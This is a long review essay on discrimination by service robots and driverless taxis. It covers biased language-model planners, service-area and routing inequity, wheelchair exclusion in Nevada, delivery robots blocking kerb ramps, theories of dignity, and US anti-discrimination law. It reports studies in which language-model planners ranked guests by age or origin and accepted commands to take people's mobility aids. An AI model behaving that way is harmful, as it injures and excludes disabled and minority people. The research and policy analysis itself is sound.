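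Tom and Mary differ in age, sex and origin, so the result cannot show which trait affected the choice. Liu, Yu and colleagues suggest that the models treated Mary as more experienced with sensitive matters. To support a general claim about any protected group, the experiment would need many more pairs, each differing in only one trait.

One reason for the contrast, which nobody has yet tested directly, may be that the street scenes gave the models a strong reason to stop for everyone, whereas the two offices were equally good destinations. When options are equally good, even a weak association with age or origin can decide the choice. If so, the risk from service robots is greatest in ordinary situations where two people have an equal claim, such as when guests arrive together.

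Two other studies looked at what newer models write about people, without asking a robot to act. Korpan (2025), in *Encoding Inequity*, had GPT-4o describe a care robot for people with each of 138 identity labels. Descriptions for disabled people scored 0.125 on an automatic measure of positive tone, compared with 0.153 for age labels and also for race, ethnicity and nationality labels. The gap may partly come from medical vocabulary, and Korpan generated only one description per label. Khazaie, Radwan and Raza (2026), in *FairLens*, showed image-language models photographs of faces with questions that cannot be answered from a face. The models routinely inferred threat, illness or occupation instead of declining to answer, and the weakest model did so on 99% of such questions. The problem that Hundt and colleagues found with "doctor" and "criminal" in CLIP therefore persists in newer models,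 at least in those that answer questions.

Identity labels still change some planners' choices, but the direction and size of the change are much less stable. In the street test, Qwen-3's choices would be unacceptable in any service, while GPT-4o treated people almost equally. Disability has the most consistent effect across models. None of these planning experiments used a language model released in 2026. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) tests a recent model, GPT-5.4, but it gives the identities to the software agents and compares their choices, so it doesn't show how the model would treat a Black or disabled customer.

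### Models that turn images directly into movement

A vision-language-action model takes a camera image and an instruction and outputs the robot's movements, with no written description in between. *Gemini Robotics* (2025) describes one from Google, along with a related model that reasons about scenes and makes plans. Google tested the planning model on questions drawn from real injury records, such as whether an 82-year-old should balance on a chair to reach a mug. Such a test measures whether the model recognises danger, so it would not reveal a robot that recognises danger equally well for everyone but brings one person's mug later than another's.

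There appears to be no published test of whether vision-language-action models treat people differently depending on who they are. The closest is the 2022 experiment with blocks, because the model it tested, CLIPort, also turned an image and a command into a movement.

Research on how these models follow instructions gives a reason to run such a test. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) splits the choice of action into two factors:

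p(action | image, instruction) ∝ p(action | image) × p(instruction | action, image)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The first factor is what the model would tend to do based on the scene alone, and the second is how well the instruction fits each action. Training data often contain many images but little variety in the wording of instructions, so the first factor can dominate, and the robot does what it usually does in such scenes instead of what it was told. The study concerned objects and tasks, not people. But if the same imbalance affects scenes with people, a hotel robot told to serve guests in order of arrival could be influenced more by what the guests look like than by the instruction.

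## Where robots operate and whom they exclude or obstruct

A robot with good sensors and unbiased planning software can still exclude people. Its operator chooses which streets it covers, its manufacturer sets the floor height and door width, and an engineer sets the target that its route software optimises. These choices affect groups differently even when no model responds to race, age or disability, because people of different ages, races and incomes tend to live in different parts of a city, and some people cannot climb into a car or step off a kerb.

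### Service areas

A driverless taxi company accepts only trips that start and end inside a boundary it has drawn. No published study appears to compare the race and income of people inside and outside Waymo's 2026 boundaries. The nearest evidence comes from *Examining the determinants of robotaxi demand in San Francisco*, a 2025 project that matched robotaxi trips from September 2023 to August 2024 with data on streets, jobs and residents. Trips were more common in census tracts that had many jobs, mixed land uses and good walkability, and less common in "disadvantaged communities" and "equity priority communities", official labels that planners use partly to identify areas with many low-income households.

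The project uses the number of trips to measure demand, but trips also depend on supply. People may have travelled less because the fare was too high or because the nearest car was 15 minutes away. If an operator sends idle cars to the busiest tracts, waits grow longer elsewhere and people there take fewer trips, which gives the operator less reason to send cars to them. Similar factors influenced conventional ride-hailing, so driverless cars may have continued an existing gap rather than created a new one.

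The project would be hard to repeat on the larger 2026 network because operators ask the California regulator to redact much of what they report, according to *Millions of Trips, “Waymo” Empty Miles* (2026). Maps also go out of date quickly. Waymo scheduled the October 2026 expansion that Lambert describes for a single week.

Even good neighbourhood data can mislead about who benefits from a service. Hyland and Ahmed (2023), in *Equity Implications of Robo-Taxis on Job Accessibility*, simulated individual workers and estimated how much shared driverless taxis would improve each one's access to jobs. They then grouped the workers by census tract, as most studies of service areas do. For both age and income, the pattern across tracts was the reverse of the pattern across individuals. A service area that includes a poor district may therefore mainly benefit the better-off people who live there.

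People who live inside a robotaxi service area may still be unable to get a ride. Waymo admitted riders gradually in Denver, San Diego and Tampa after tens of thousands had signed up (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Price is a more lasting barrier. *Steering Autonomous Vehicles Toward Equity* modelled access to jobs and public amenities in Atlanta and Los Angeles. In most scenarios, driverless ride-hailing improved access meaningfully only if fares fell below half the usual level for human-driven services.

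Some cities try to steer companies towards neglected districts. San José offers them an "Equity Atlas" that identifies communities with greater needs and fewer resources, as Lorinc reported in the magazine *Western City* in 2026. The atlas gives companies information but doesn't remove their commercial reason to start where people already take many rides.

### Routes and residential segregation

Route-planning software can exclude people within a robot's service area. *Fair navigation planning* (Brandão, Jirotka and colleagues, 2020) examines this problem using an imaginary rescue drone in Oxford. The drone leaves a base in the city centre, looks for people who need help after a disaster, and must return before its battery runs out. Its software uses 2011 census data on where people live to send it to densely populated areas.

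A smaller invented example shows how segregation affects the drone's route. Suppose a city has ten central blocks with 600 residents each, of whom 10% are over 65, and ten outer blocks with 300 residents each, of whom 40% are over 65. People over 65 make up 20% of the city's residents. The drone can search any ten blocks per trip, because the example ignores the distance between them.

| | Ten central blocks | Five central and five outer blocks |
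|---|---|---|
| People found | 6,000 | 4,500 |
| People over 65 found | 600 | 900 |
| Chance of finding a person over 65 | 33% | 50% |
| Chance of finding a younger person | 75% | 50% |

Software that maximises the number of people found will choose the central blocks. Although it has no data on age, it makes a younger resident more than twice as likely to be found as an older one.

The second route satisfies a constraint called demographic parity, under which the drone is equally likely to find a member of any group. Write p(a) for the share of people along the path who belong to group a, and q(a) for that group's share of the city. The constraint is

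p(a) = q(a) for every group a

In the example, parity means that the robot reaches 1,500 fewer people, or a quarter of the total. Whether that is justified depends on the task. Brandão and colleagues note that disaster ethics gives priority to those most at risk, which would favour older residents, but a planner that applied parity to ethnicity might have to pass over people in danger to get the proportions right.

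Exact parity is rarely possible on a real map, so Brandão and colleagues used two objectives. The planner should find as many people as possible and also keep the mix of people along the path close to the city's. They measured the second by the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 when the two mixes are identical and 1 when they have no group in common. With m(a) as the average of p(a) and q(a), its standard form is

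unfairness = √(½ Σ p(a) log₂[p(a)/m(a)] + ½ Σ q(a) log₂[q(a)/m(a)])

The formula in the paper's appendix compares p and q directly and has no upper limit, but the paper describes a scale from 0 to 1, which fits the standard version. In the invented city, the central route scores 0.12 and the mixed route scores 0.

The software then searched for paths on which neither objective could improve without making the other worse. For comparison, the team also simulated a thorough search of about one square kilometre around the base. Because Oxford's centre is full of students, more than half the people found in that search were aged 20 to 24, an age group that makes up about 15% of the city. On the new paths, the group's share was 17% to 22%. The path that found the most people also found slightly more than the thorough search did. Much of the improvement in fairness was therefore possible without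 finding fewer people, and only further improvement reduced the number found.

Ordinary route planners cannot easily make the same calculation. Methods such as A*, a standard route-finding algorithm, add up a penalty for each step. The right penalty for visiting another block of students depends on whom the drone has already found, so no fixed penalty per block is correct. A block of students and a block of pensioners may balance each other, but a planner that scores each block separately by how far its residents differ from the city average will avoid both. When Brandão and colleagues scored blocks this way, the resulting paths were about twice as unfair.

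The choice of target also affects whom the robot finds. It found fewer men and fewer women on a path planned to find equal numbers of each than on one planned to match the city's actual proportions. When the team optimised the path for ethnicity, it remained skewed by age and sex.

These simulations cover a single trip, and the census records where people live, not where they are during the day. Still, the mechanism applies to delivery robots and driverless taxis, for which waiting time would be the natural measure to equalise. Brandão and colleagues suggest guaranteeing acceptable waits in every area. They also warn against basing fares on the risk of theft or vandalism, because residents of high-crime areas would pay more as well as having to live with the crime.

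Delivery robots can disturb people along their routes, including those who order nothing. A 2023 simulation by Zhou and Brandão, summarised in Civic and Responsible AI's *Robots, safety, and bias*, found that delivery drones could create noise hotspots far beyond their warehouses and charging stations, loud enough to interfere with people's activities. Delivery by conventional van is already unequal, however. *Evaluating spatial inequity in last-mile delivery* estimated household deliveries and exposure to van traffic in 41 US metropolitan areas and found racial and income inequities.

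### Wheelchair users and driverless taxis in Nevada

Vehicle design can shut people out completely. Kelsey Brickl, a disability rights advocate, has a power wheelchair that weighs 388 pounds (176 kilograms) and does not fold. She cannot move from it to a car seat, so she cannot use a Waymo car.

On 21 August 2026, the Nevada Transportation Authority approved Waymo's application, allowing it to operate up to 1,000 driverless vehicles for one year (Girnus, 2026, *As Waymo expands fleet, some wheelchair users will be left at curb*). State law requires driverless taxi companies to adopt policies against disability discrimination. A company without an accessible vehicle must direct the passenger to another provider or means of transport that is wheelchair accessible, "if available".

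Streetsblog describes the rule as a duty to provide accessible vehicles on request, but the wording that Girnus quotes appears to let a company comply by referring the passenger elsewhere. It is unclear what the company must do if there is nowhere to refer them. Brickl's search for a ride from Las Vegas airport shows that accessible rides can be hard to find. One company quoted her hotel $373 each way. Another wanted $254 but could not take a wheelchair over 300 pounds. She eventually switched to a hotel that sold a $1,000 arrival package with transport included.

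Brickl filed an emergency petition on 26 August, asking the authority to reconsider and halt the rollout until Waymo showed how it would accommodate wheelchair users like her. The authority replied that a person who was not a party to the application could challenge the decision only in court. Brickl argues that Nevada law lets people with a direct and substantial interest intervene, and Streetsblog reports that the law also allows petitions for reversal within 15 days. Brickl, who lives in New York, told Girnus that her disabilities made emergency litigation in another state unrealistic.

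Waymo responded that it would comply with Nevada's accessibility requirements and was assessing how to go beyond them in Las Vegas. It did not say which company would carry the passengers it could not carry itself. On 10 September, Streetsblog reported that Waymo still had no contract for accessible rides in the state and that the authority still said it did not have to respond to the petition. The approval remained in place. The authority has said it will address access before issuing the final permit, so Waymo may still have to produce a plan.

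Waymo attributes the problem to the supply of vehicles. In July 2026, a spokesperson told a committee of the District of Columbia Council that the company had not found a fully wheelchair-accessible electric vehicle that could take its technology. Batteries in the floor of an electric car get in the way of a ramp. But this explanation is less persuasive for the industry as a whole, because Amazon designed its Zoox robotaxi from scratch and it cannot take wheelchairs either. Nevada also approved 5,000 vehicles for Tesla, which says it is developing an accessible model, and 1,000 for Uber's subsidiary Aviari. In September, it was unclear whether either company would offer accessible rides.

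### Kerb ramps and narrow pavements

Delivery robots can obstruct people who never asked for their services. In October 2019, Emily Ackerman, a wheelchair user and doctoral student at the University of Pittsburgh, was crossing a busy street when a Starship delivery robot on the kerb ramp blocked her way off the road as the traffic light changed. The company briefly withdrew the robot after she described the encounter on Twitter. *Co-designing Accessible Public Robots* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2024) recounts, without naming her, that some people accused her of whining because the robot had not hit her.

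Better detection alone might not have prevented this. Robots usually stop when they cannot determine how to proceed or have to wait for traffic. Most pedestrians can easily walk around a stationary robot, but a wheelchair user's only way onto the pavement may be a ramp that a wheeled robot also needs.

US guidelines for pavements and kerb ramps recommend a clear width of at least 48 inches (122 centimetres). According to measurements given by Han and colleagues, a Starship robot is at least 55 centimetres wide, so it needs at least 125 centimetres to pass a wheelchair 70 centimetres wide, even with no gap between them. FedEx's larger Roxo robot is at least 71 centimetres wide, which raises the total to 141. On a pavement of the minimum width, either the robot or the wheelchair user therefore has to back up or leave the pavement.

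Han and colleagues interviewed 15 people with mobility disabilities by video call. Most used wheelchairs, and the average age was 32.5. They watched a video of a working delivery robot, looked at pictures of others, and answered questions about size, speed, distance and ways of communicating. All 15 worried about scarce pavement space and about access to kerb ramps. Several said they would leave the pavement to let a robot pass, though one pointed out that it might be hard to find a way back up, and another that a wheelchair sinks into wet grass. Fourteen reacted negatively to a picture of several robots together.

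Three participants said that a robot can be a problem even when it stops, because a wheelchair user whose path it blocks has to steer around it, which takes time and physical effort in a manual chair. Nine wanted robots to announce themselves when turning, changing speed or approaching. Participants disagreed about robot size, because large robots take up more space and small ones are harder to see from a distance. Still, 80% were interested in using delivery robots themselves.

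Han and colleagues also interviewed eight roboticists, four from industry and four from universities, who said companies often deal with accessibility only after problems arise. The team then ran four workshops, each pairing a disabled participant with a roboticist to design a robot together. The study is good evidence of what can go wrong and why, but not of how often, because participants responded mainly to pictures, videos and imagined encounters.

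Nobody appears to publish counts of blocked wheelchair users, so the recent evidence consists of individual incidents. In September 2025, a video from West Hollywood showed a Serve robot getting in the way of Mark Chaney, who uses a mobility scooter. A year later, several robots from another company, Coco, blocked a Chicago pavement at the start of the day's operations. Coco blamed a deployment error that made them all reroute at once and said it cleared them within minutes, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Delivery robots clog Chicago sidewalk* (2026). A runner filmed the robots, but a wheelchair user arriving then could have been stuck until they moved.

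Local and state rules differ widely. San Francisco decided in 2017 to limit robots to three per company and nine citywide, and Toronto banned them from pavements in 2021 after disability advocates objected. Pennsylvania, by contrast, defines delivery robots as pedestrians and lets them travel at up to 12 miles per hour, about four times walking pace. Limiting the number of robots makes encounters rarer but does not keep any particular ramp clear. Requiring robots to wait away from kerb ramps and give way to anyone approaching a ramp would more directly address what happened to Ackerman.

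### Human drivers, guide dogs and the case for robots

Human drivers also exclude people. *Racial and Gender Discrimination in Transportation Network Companies* (Ge et al., 2016) reports field experiments in which research assistants took nearly 1,500 ride-hailing trips in Seattle and Boston. In Seattle, Black passengers waited up to 35% longer for a driver to accept them. In Boston, each assistant booked some trips under an African American-sounding name and others under a white-sounding one, and drivers cancelled more than twice as often when the name sounded African American.

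The app's design affected how drivers could discriminate. Uber drivers at the time saw a passenger's name only after accepting a trip, so they had to cancel to avoid someone, while Lyft drivers saw the name and photograph beforehand and could ignore the request. In Anne Brown's Los Angeles experiment, described in Streetsblog San Francisco's *Transfers Magazine* (2019), Black riders waited longer than white riders for both taxis and ride-hailing cars, but the gap was several minutes for taxis and under two minutes for ride-hailing. Taking some of the choice away from drivers seems to have helped. A driverless car removes the driver's choice entirely, although the dispatch software could still treat passengers differently.

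Human drivers discriminate against pedestrians too. *Racial Bias in Driver Yielding Behavior at Crosswalks* (Goddard et al., 2015) reports an experiment at a crossing without traffic lights in Portland, Oregon. Three Black men and three white men, dressed alike, stepped up to cross in the same way. The Black men waited 32% longer, and about twice as many cars passed them before one stopped. The study covered one crossing, six pedestrians and 88 trials, which is too little to estimate a national rate. A driverless car could avoid this bias if its software gives way to everyone by the same rule, but software that learns from human driving, or a language model like those tested by Yoldas and colleagues, could bring it back.

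Blind passengers have perhaps the clearest reason to prefer a car without a driver, because drivers regularly refuse people with guide dogs. This practice is at issue in federal suits against Uber and Lyft. In 2021 an arbitrator ordered Uber to pay $1.1 million to Lisa Irving, a blind woman whose drivers had refused her rides or harassed her over her guide dog on 14 occasions. The National Federation of the Blind, a US membership organisation, has long supported driverless cars, provided that blind people can operate them without sighted help and the law does not require a licensed driver in the car. The first condition matters because a blind passenger has to find the car at the kerb without a driver to call out.

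Brickl accepts that Waymo's cars may be good for blind people but objects to the company marketing "accessibility" while excluding wheelchair users like her. She worries more that driverless fleets will take business from the few services that can carry heavy power wheelchairs. A blind passenger refused by one ride-hailing driver may find another who accepts, but a wheelchair that does not fit in one Waymo car will not fit in the next. No study has yet measured whether driverless taxis reduce the number of accessible vehicles in the cities they enter.

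## How physical action changes the harm

Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) argue in *Embodied AI* that bias is more harmful in a robot than in ordinary software because it can have immediate and irreversible physical consequences. In their hypothetical example, a peacekeeping robot discriminates by skin colour and mistakenly injures a passer-by. *The Algorithmic Blind Spot* (2026) gives reasons to worry more about software without a body. Biased programs already affect millions of people, and victims find the bias hard to detect and contest because the programs look objective. The paper criticises the debate about rights for robots, but its argument is also relevant to robots that discriminate.

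### A loan decision and a delivery robot

Suppose a lender's program wrongly turns down an applicant, and a delivery robot fails to give way to a pedestrian. Bias caused both errors.

| | Loan program | Delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| Bodily injury | Only indirectly, if at all | Possible on contact |
| Undoing it | The lender can approve the loan later | The operator can move the robot but cannot undo a fracture |
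| Time to object | Days or weeks | Under a second before a collision, minutes if the robot is only in the way |
| Choice | The applicant asked for the loan | A bystander asked for nothing |
| Humiliation before others | The applicant usually reads the refusal alone | Other people on the pavement may be watching |

The contrast is greatest in a collision, because a car that detects someone a second too late leaves nobody time to object.

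In other respects, the difference between robots and software is smaller. Biased software in courts and hospitals can also deprive people of their liberty or damage their health, and an appeal can't undo a month in jail. Having weeks to object is of little use to applicants who don't know that the program treats other people better. People also don't always choose to deal with software. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2022), a classification of harms caused by algorithms, includes image software that assigns people to groups without their knowledge or consent, for example by giving a non-binary person a gender. A robot can make the same mistake aloud by calling the person "sir" in a full lobby.

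### Expected harm with equal error rates

A simple model puts these differences together:

expected harm to a group = encounters × rate of worse treatment × severity × chance that nobody corrects it in time

Suppose a delivery robot fails to give way in 1% of its encounters with people on foot and 1% of its encounters with wheelchair users. A test that compared only error rates would find no discrimination. All the numbers in the table are invented.

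| | People on foot | Wheelchair users |
|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Robot fails to give way | 1% | 1% |
| Nobody corrects it in time | 10% | 50% |
| Time lost in each uncorrected case | 1 minute | 6 minutes |
| Expected harm | 20 minutes | 600 minutes |

The robot makes the same number of errors with wheelchair users as with other people, but wheelchair users lose 30 times as much time because they often cannot steer around it. Better driving alone would reduce the time they lose to 20 minutes only if the robot failed to give way to them no more than once in 3,000 encounters.

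In practice, groups differ in size, so comparing the total time each group loses can hide the problem. If people on foot lost 400 minutes over 400,000 encounters and wheelchair users lost 600 minutes in total, an operator might see little wrong, even though wheelchair users lost 30 times as much time per encounter. Totals also depend on where people live, because residents along a busy delivery route meet more robots.

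The formula multiplies averages, so it understates the harm when the worst failures are also the hardest to correct. Suppose half of a robot's failures have a severity of 1 and go uncorrected 10% of the time, while the other half have a severity of 9 and go uncorrected 90% of the time. Multiplying the average severity by the average chance of going uncorrected gives 5 × 0.5 = 2.5 per failure, but calculating each half separately and then averaging gives 4.1. Collisions fit this pattern because higher speed worsens the injury and leaves less time to prevent it. Calculating each kind of act separately is safer, and it avoids having to measure a broken wrist and an insult in the same unit.

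### Seven kinds of physical act

A collision leaves the clearest evidence of injury, but the damage alone does not show whether the robot would have hit someone else in the same situation. *Liability regimes in the age of AI* (2022) describes a hypothetical case in which a robot at a school fails to perceive a child with darker skin, hits the child and breaks the child's glasses. In a variation, the robot hits an autistic child because it responds badly to unexpected behaviour.

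Obstruction, delay and refusal also cause measurable losses, such as wasted time, a missed appointment or the price of another ride. The measurable loss can be tiny. A guest who waits six minutes for a luggage robot has lost very little, and will mind mainly if the robot passed them over because of who they are.

A robot that keeps a greater distance from some people usually causes them no measurable loss. If it stops two metres from Muslim guests and one metre from everyone else, the Muslim guests still get the same meal, unless they cannot reach the tray.

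A care robot can bruise a person by gripping too hard, but taking their arm without asking may harm only their dignity. Taking away a cane or wheelchair can leave its owner unable to get around, even if the robot never touches them. Azeem and colleagues found that language models accepted instructions to take people's mobility aids, so robots that use such models to carry out spoken commands could do this in practice.

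A security robot that follows someone around a car park mainly harms their dignity. If it sends a report and a guard or police officer then stops the person, they may be searched, arrested or physically injured. Human staff also follow customers because of race, and US courts have often allowed it. *The Customer Caste*, a law review article, describes federal rulings that let shops follow and watch people of colour and let restaurants give them inferior service, and argues that the courts have misread the statutes.

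### Dignity in public accommodations law

Those rulings fit poorly with the reasons Congress gave for Title II of the Civil Rights Act. The Heart of Atlanta Motel refused to rent any of its 216 rooms to Black travellers, and it sued to keep that policy after the Act passed. The motel lost in the U.S. Supreme Court in *Heart of Atlanta Motel, Inc. v. United States* (1964). The Court relied on Congress's power over interstate commerce, because Black travellers often had to go great distances to find a room and this kind of discrimination disrupted travel between states.

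Congress passed Title II under its power to regulate commerce, but the Court recognised that the law had a broader purpose. It cited the Senate Commerce Committee, which had described Title II's fundamental object as addressing "the deprivation of personal dignity that surely accompanies denials of equal access". Justice Goldberg quoted more of the committee's report in a concurring opinion. The committee wrote that discrimination was "not simply dollars and cents, hamburgers and movies", but also the humiliation of a person who "is told that he is unacceptable as a member of the public", and the inability to explain to a child why good manners and education would not bring equal treatment.

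The committee had heard this argument from Roy Wilkins, executive secretary of the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People. According to Time's *The Root of the Spirit*, Wilkins testified that refusals of service very often harm the body, "but always they strike at the root of the human spirit". He asked the senators to imagine being darker in colour and planning a family drive from Virginia to the Gulf Coast of Mississippi. They would have to work out where the family could eat, sleep and use a toilet.

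Discrimination by a service robot usually does more harm to dignity than to commerce. Hardly anyone will cancel a trip because a robot took another guest's bags first, but a guest who has to wait because of their race may still feel the humiliation that the committee described. However, the senators were thinking of human innkeepers, who, unlike robots, can despise a guest.

### Insult without contempt

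Some philosophers consider discrimination wrong because of the discriminator's state of mind, such as contempt. *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2017) points out that such theories do not transfer naturally to algorithms. A robot feels no contempt, so under these theories one that always serves Sikh guests last may do something bad, but it does not wrongfully discriminate. *The Theory of Artificial Immutability* (2022) agrees that an algorithm cannot intend to demean anyone, and attributes any such attitude to the people who develop or deploy it. They may be at fault even if they never chose to disadvantage anyone, because failing to test for bias can amount to deliberately ignoring it.

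Expressive theories concern what an act means. In *Equal Protection in the Key of Respect*, Hellman treats wrongful discrimination as demeaning action and questions whether humiliation is the right concept. Humiliation is a feeling, and an act can demean someone who doesn't feel it. An act's meaning comes from its social setting, whatever the actor was thinking. If a hotel robot rolls past a Black family to serve white guests who arrived later, the history of segregated hotels gives that act a meaning it would not have if the robot passed over guests in blue shirts.

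Maeda applies Hellman's theory to COMPAS, a program that estimates whether defendants will reoffend, and argues that the theory's treatment of power needs revising because it assumes a human discriminator. With a service robot, the operator is the obvious holder of power because it decides who gets the service and can change or withdraw the robot. Robot behaviour poses a harder problem because it has few settled meanings. A customer knows what it means when a waiter looks at them and walks away, but a robot that turns away may need to recharge.

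*The Technology of Outrage* (2024) argues that automation itself can also insult people, because they feel dehumanised when a machine with no understanding of fairness makes decisions that would weigh on a person's conscience. This explains unequal treatment only if some customers get a robot while others get a person, since a robot that serves one guest before another makes the decision for both.

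Effects-based theories focus on what happened to the victim, and experiments show that robots can make people feel excluded. In *Excluded by Robots* (Erel, Cohen and colleagues, 2021), 36 young adults each played a ball-tossing game with two robots, one resembling a desk lamp and the other a ball on a dome. A hidden magnet moved the ball, so the robots seemed to be choosing where to send it. In one group of 12, each person received only 4 of the 39 tosses, and 11 of them described being left out. The group reported lower mood and a weaker sense of control, belonging and meaningful existence than people who got an equal share. Their self-esteem did not fall significantly. Several were surprised to feel this way about machines.

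The robots in that game favoured each other, so the experiment does not show how it feels when a robot prefers another person. *Beyond Attention* (Arlinghaus, Ashok and colleagues, 2025) came closer to that situation by having a humanoid robot called Ameca interview 35 students in groups of five. Students' sense of being ignored rose more sharply once they received less than about 11% of the robot's questions and responses, roughly half an equal share. Where they stood predicted how much attention they got. Gender, age, height and skill in German had no significant effect, though a study this small could miss a modest one. Most of the students also thought position was what mattered, so people can evidently feel excluded by a robot without believing it is prejudiced against them.

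An accent can have the same effect. ITI/LARSyS's *Robotic ostracism and children* gives the example of a child whom the voice assistant Siri cannot understand, although it always understands the child's friends. The child may feel left out even though nobody designed Siri to exclude them.

Robots may humiliate people less than human staff do. *Service robots, agency and embarrassing service encounters* reports that customers feel less embarrassed with a service robot than with an employee, because the robot seems less able to act on its own intentions. This helps someone discussing a medical problem, but it gives less protection to a guest whom a robot passes over in a crowded lobby, because other guests are watching.

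The two kinds of theory give different results for a deaf guest who never learns that the robot offered help to everyone else. The guest feels no humiliation, so the only harm under an effects-based theory is the lost help, while under an expressive theory the act can also be demeaning. The difference is reversed for a student who felt ignored because of where they stood. That student was hurt but not discriminated against, because discrimination, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, depends on membership of a certain type of social group. Hurt feelings can therefore show that a robot injured someone's dignity, but showing that it discriminated requires a comparison between groups. The Senate committee's sentence is compatible with both theories because it mentions both what a person feels and what the person "is told". Under either theory, a robot can cause the injury without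 feeling contempt.

### Reach, witnesses and the robot that stops

Software can harm far more people than a single robot can. If a program makes a million decisions while a robot has 10,000 encounters, and both have the same error rate and chance of correction, the robot's errors must be 100 times as severe to do the same total harm. A broken hip might be that severe, but a wait for luggage would not.

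Each robot acts in one place, but a whole fleet may run the same software. A fault in how Waymo's cars detect children could therefore recur at thousands of crossings before anyone noticed the pattern, although a single update could also remove the fault from every car.

People can witness a robot's physical actions. Someone stuck behind a robot can see and film what is blocking the way, whereas a rejected loan applicant sees only a letter. But witnesses may not be very angry. *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, by Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, found that people react less strongly when an algorithm discriminates than when a person does, because they think the algorithm lacks prejudice. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) warns that this weaker reaction could help make stereotypes seem normal, although its participants blamed the developer and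 user more when a system discriminated.

People's reactions may also depend on how much damage they can see. *How Humans Judge Machines*, which compares Americans' reactions to written scenarios, concludes that people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes. If this also holds for robots on the street, a collision will cause an outcry, but a robot that keeps its distance from Black customers may not.

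Perlo and colleagues are therefore right about collisions and acts that take away a person's means of moving. Their claim is much weaker for refusals and short delays, where a robot does roughly what a biased booking program would do, but in public.

It is also harder to make a robot fail safely than a loan program, because a robot still takes up space when it stops. A delivery robot that stops on a kerb ramp can harm people by blocking their way, so stopping is safe only if everyone nearby has another way past.

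## Which robot services public accommodations law covers

If a hotel robot skips a guest, the guest can sue only under a law that covers both the business and the reason for the treatment. No US federal statute covers every business and every protected characteristic. Title II of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 applies to certain kinds of premises, Section 1981 of the Civil Rights Act of 1866 applies to contracts, and the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) of 1990 applies to disability. Most states also have a broader law of their own.

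### Title II and its closed list

Title II does not cover discrimination by sex, age or disability. A hotel would not breach it if its robot's planner favored "adult" guests over "elderly" ones, as GPT-3.5 did in the luggage test.

The U.S. Code (2023) also limits the law to certain premises, including hotels and other lodging, places "principally engaged in selling food for consumption on the premises", petrol stations, and places of entertainment such as cinemas and stadiums. A guest house with no more than five rooms is exempt if the owner lives there. The law also covers some businesses because they share premises with a covered one. *A Survey of North Carolina's Public Accommodation Ordinances* (Pearson, 2023) calls these "captive establishments". For example, Title II covers a barber inside a hotel who serves its guests, but not a barber on the high street.

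Shops are the largest gap in Title II's coverage. In *The Customer Caste*, law professor Suja Thomas surveyed the case law and found that courts apply Title II to a Walmart that contains a Subway sandwich shop, but not to one with no listed business inside. A retailer could use the same security robot in two branches and be subject to Title II only in the one with a café. Title II does not cover banks or aircraft, and courts disagree about airports. Taxis are not on its list either, with or without a driver.

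The words "on the premises" could make Title II difficult to apply to delivery robots. In *Newman v. Piggie Park* (1967), a federal appeals court read them broadly and applied Title II to a chain of drive-in barbecue restaurants, even though many customers took their food away. A delivery-only kitchen with nowhere to eat would be harder to fit into Title II's list of covered businesses.

### Section 1981 and customers who were served in the end

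Section 1981 gives everyone the same right "to make and enforce contracts" as white citizens. It isn't limited to certain types of premises, so it applies to shops, airlines and robotaxi companies as well as hotels. But it covers only race, which courts take to include ancestry and ethnic background. Section 1982 protects the right to buy property, and courts interpret the two sections the same way.

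A customer who sues under Section 1981 has to show that the discrimination affected a contract. Congress widened the statute in 1991 to include "the enjoyment of all benefits, privileges, terms, and conditions of the contractual relationship". But Thomas found that courts often treat a shop's contract with a customer as starting with the decision to buy and ending with the purchase, so they don't apply the statute to what the shop does before or after.

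In one of Thomas's cases, an OfficeMax clerk called the police after two Black men came in, and officers made the men show identification. The appeals court called the incident "undoubtedly disconcerting and humiliating" but dismissed the claim because the men could still have bought something. In a Kansas case, mall guards followed a Black woman, mocked her, handcuffed her and searched her belongings. She lost because she had not named a purchase that the guards prevented.

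Courts have reasoned similarly about slow service. Black customers at a Pizza Hut in North Carolina said they waited, and eventually fetched their own menus, while staff seated and served white customers. The court found no breach of Section 1981 or Title II, because the restaurant had let them in and served them. At a Target store, a white cashier refused to serve a Hispanic customer but served the white customers before and after him. He had no claim under Section 1981 because he was able to pay another cashier.

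These rulings would make it hard to sue over many things service robots do. A luggage robot that ranks guests by apparent origin still carries the lower-ranked guest's bags, but six minutes later. If it ignores that guest completely, a human porter may step in, as the second cashier did at Target. A shop whose security robot follows Black customers around could argue that they remained free to buy. A plaintiff might prove from the robot's logs that it treated people differently because of race, yet could still lose because the court would not regard that treatment as a denial of service or of a contract.

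Thomas criticizes these rulings partly because of the statutes' wording. Title II entitles customers to "full and equal enjoyment" of a business's services, and courts have read the same words in the ADA to require more than admission. Some courts allow claims for poor service in restaurants, where the contract plainly lasts for the whole meal. A hotel stay is similar, so a guest with a booking has a better argument than a shopper who is only browsing.

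### The ADA, services "of" a place, and manufacturers

Title III of the ADA, the part on private businesses, has a much longer list of public accommodations than Title II of the Civil Rights Act. The list includes shops, banks, private hospitals and "other service establishments", and Title III applies to anyone who owns, leases or operates one.

The main case on services provided away from the premises is the Ninth Circuit's *Robles v. Domino's Pizza, LLC* (2019). Guillermo Robles, who is blind, sued because he could not fully use Domino's website and app to order a pizza. A trial judge dismissed the case, but the appeals court revived it, holding that the ADA covers the services "of" a public accommodation, not only services "in" one. Domino's restaurants were public accommodations, and the website and app were two of the main ways to order from them. The Supreme Court declined to hear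 the company's appeal.

In the Domino's case, the Ninth Circuit called the connection between the website and the physical restaurants "critical", as the law firm BCLP points out in *Ninth Circuit Issues Important Decision in Domino's Website Accessibility Action*. Harvard Law School's *Websites held to be public accommodations under the Americans with Disabilities Act* (2019) overstates the ruling by summarising it as holding that websites are themselves public accommodations. Other courts have not required a connection to a physical place. Reed Smith (2019), another law firm, cites a Massachusetts ruling that Netflix's streaming site was a public accommodation even though customers used it only at home.

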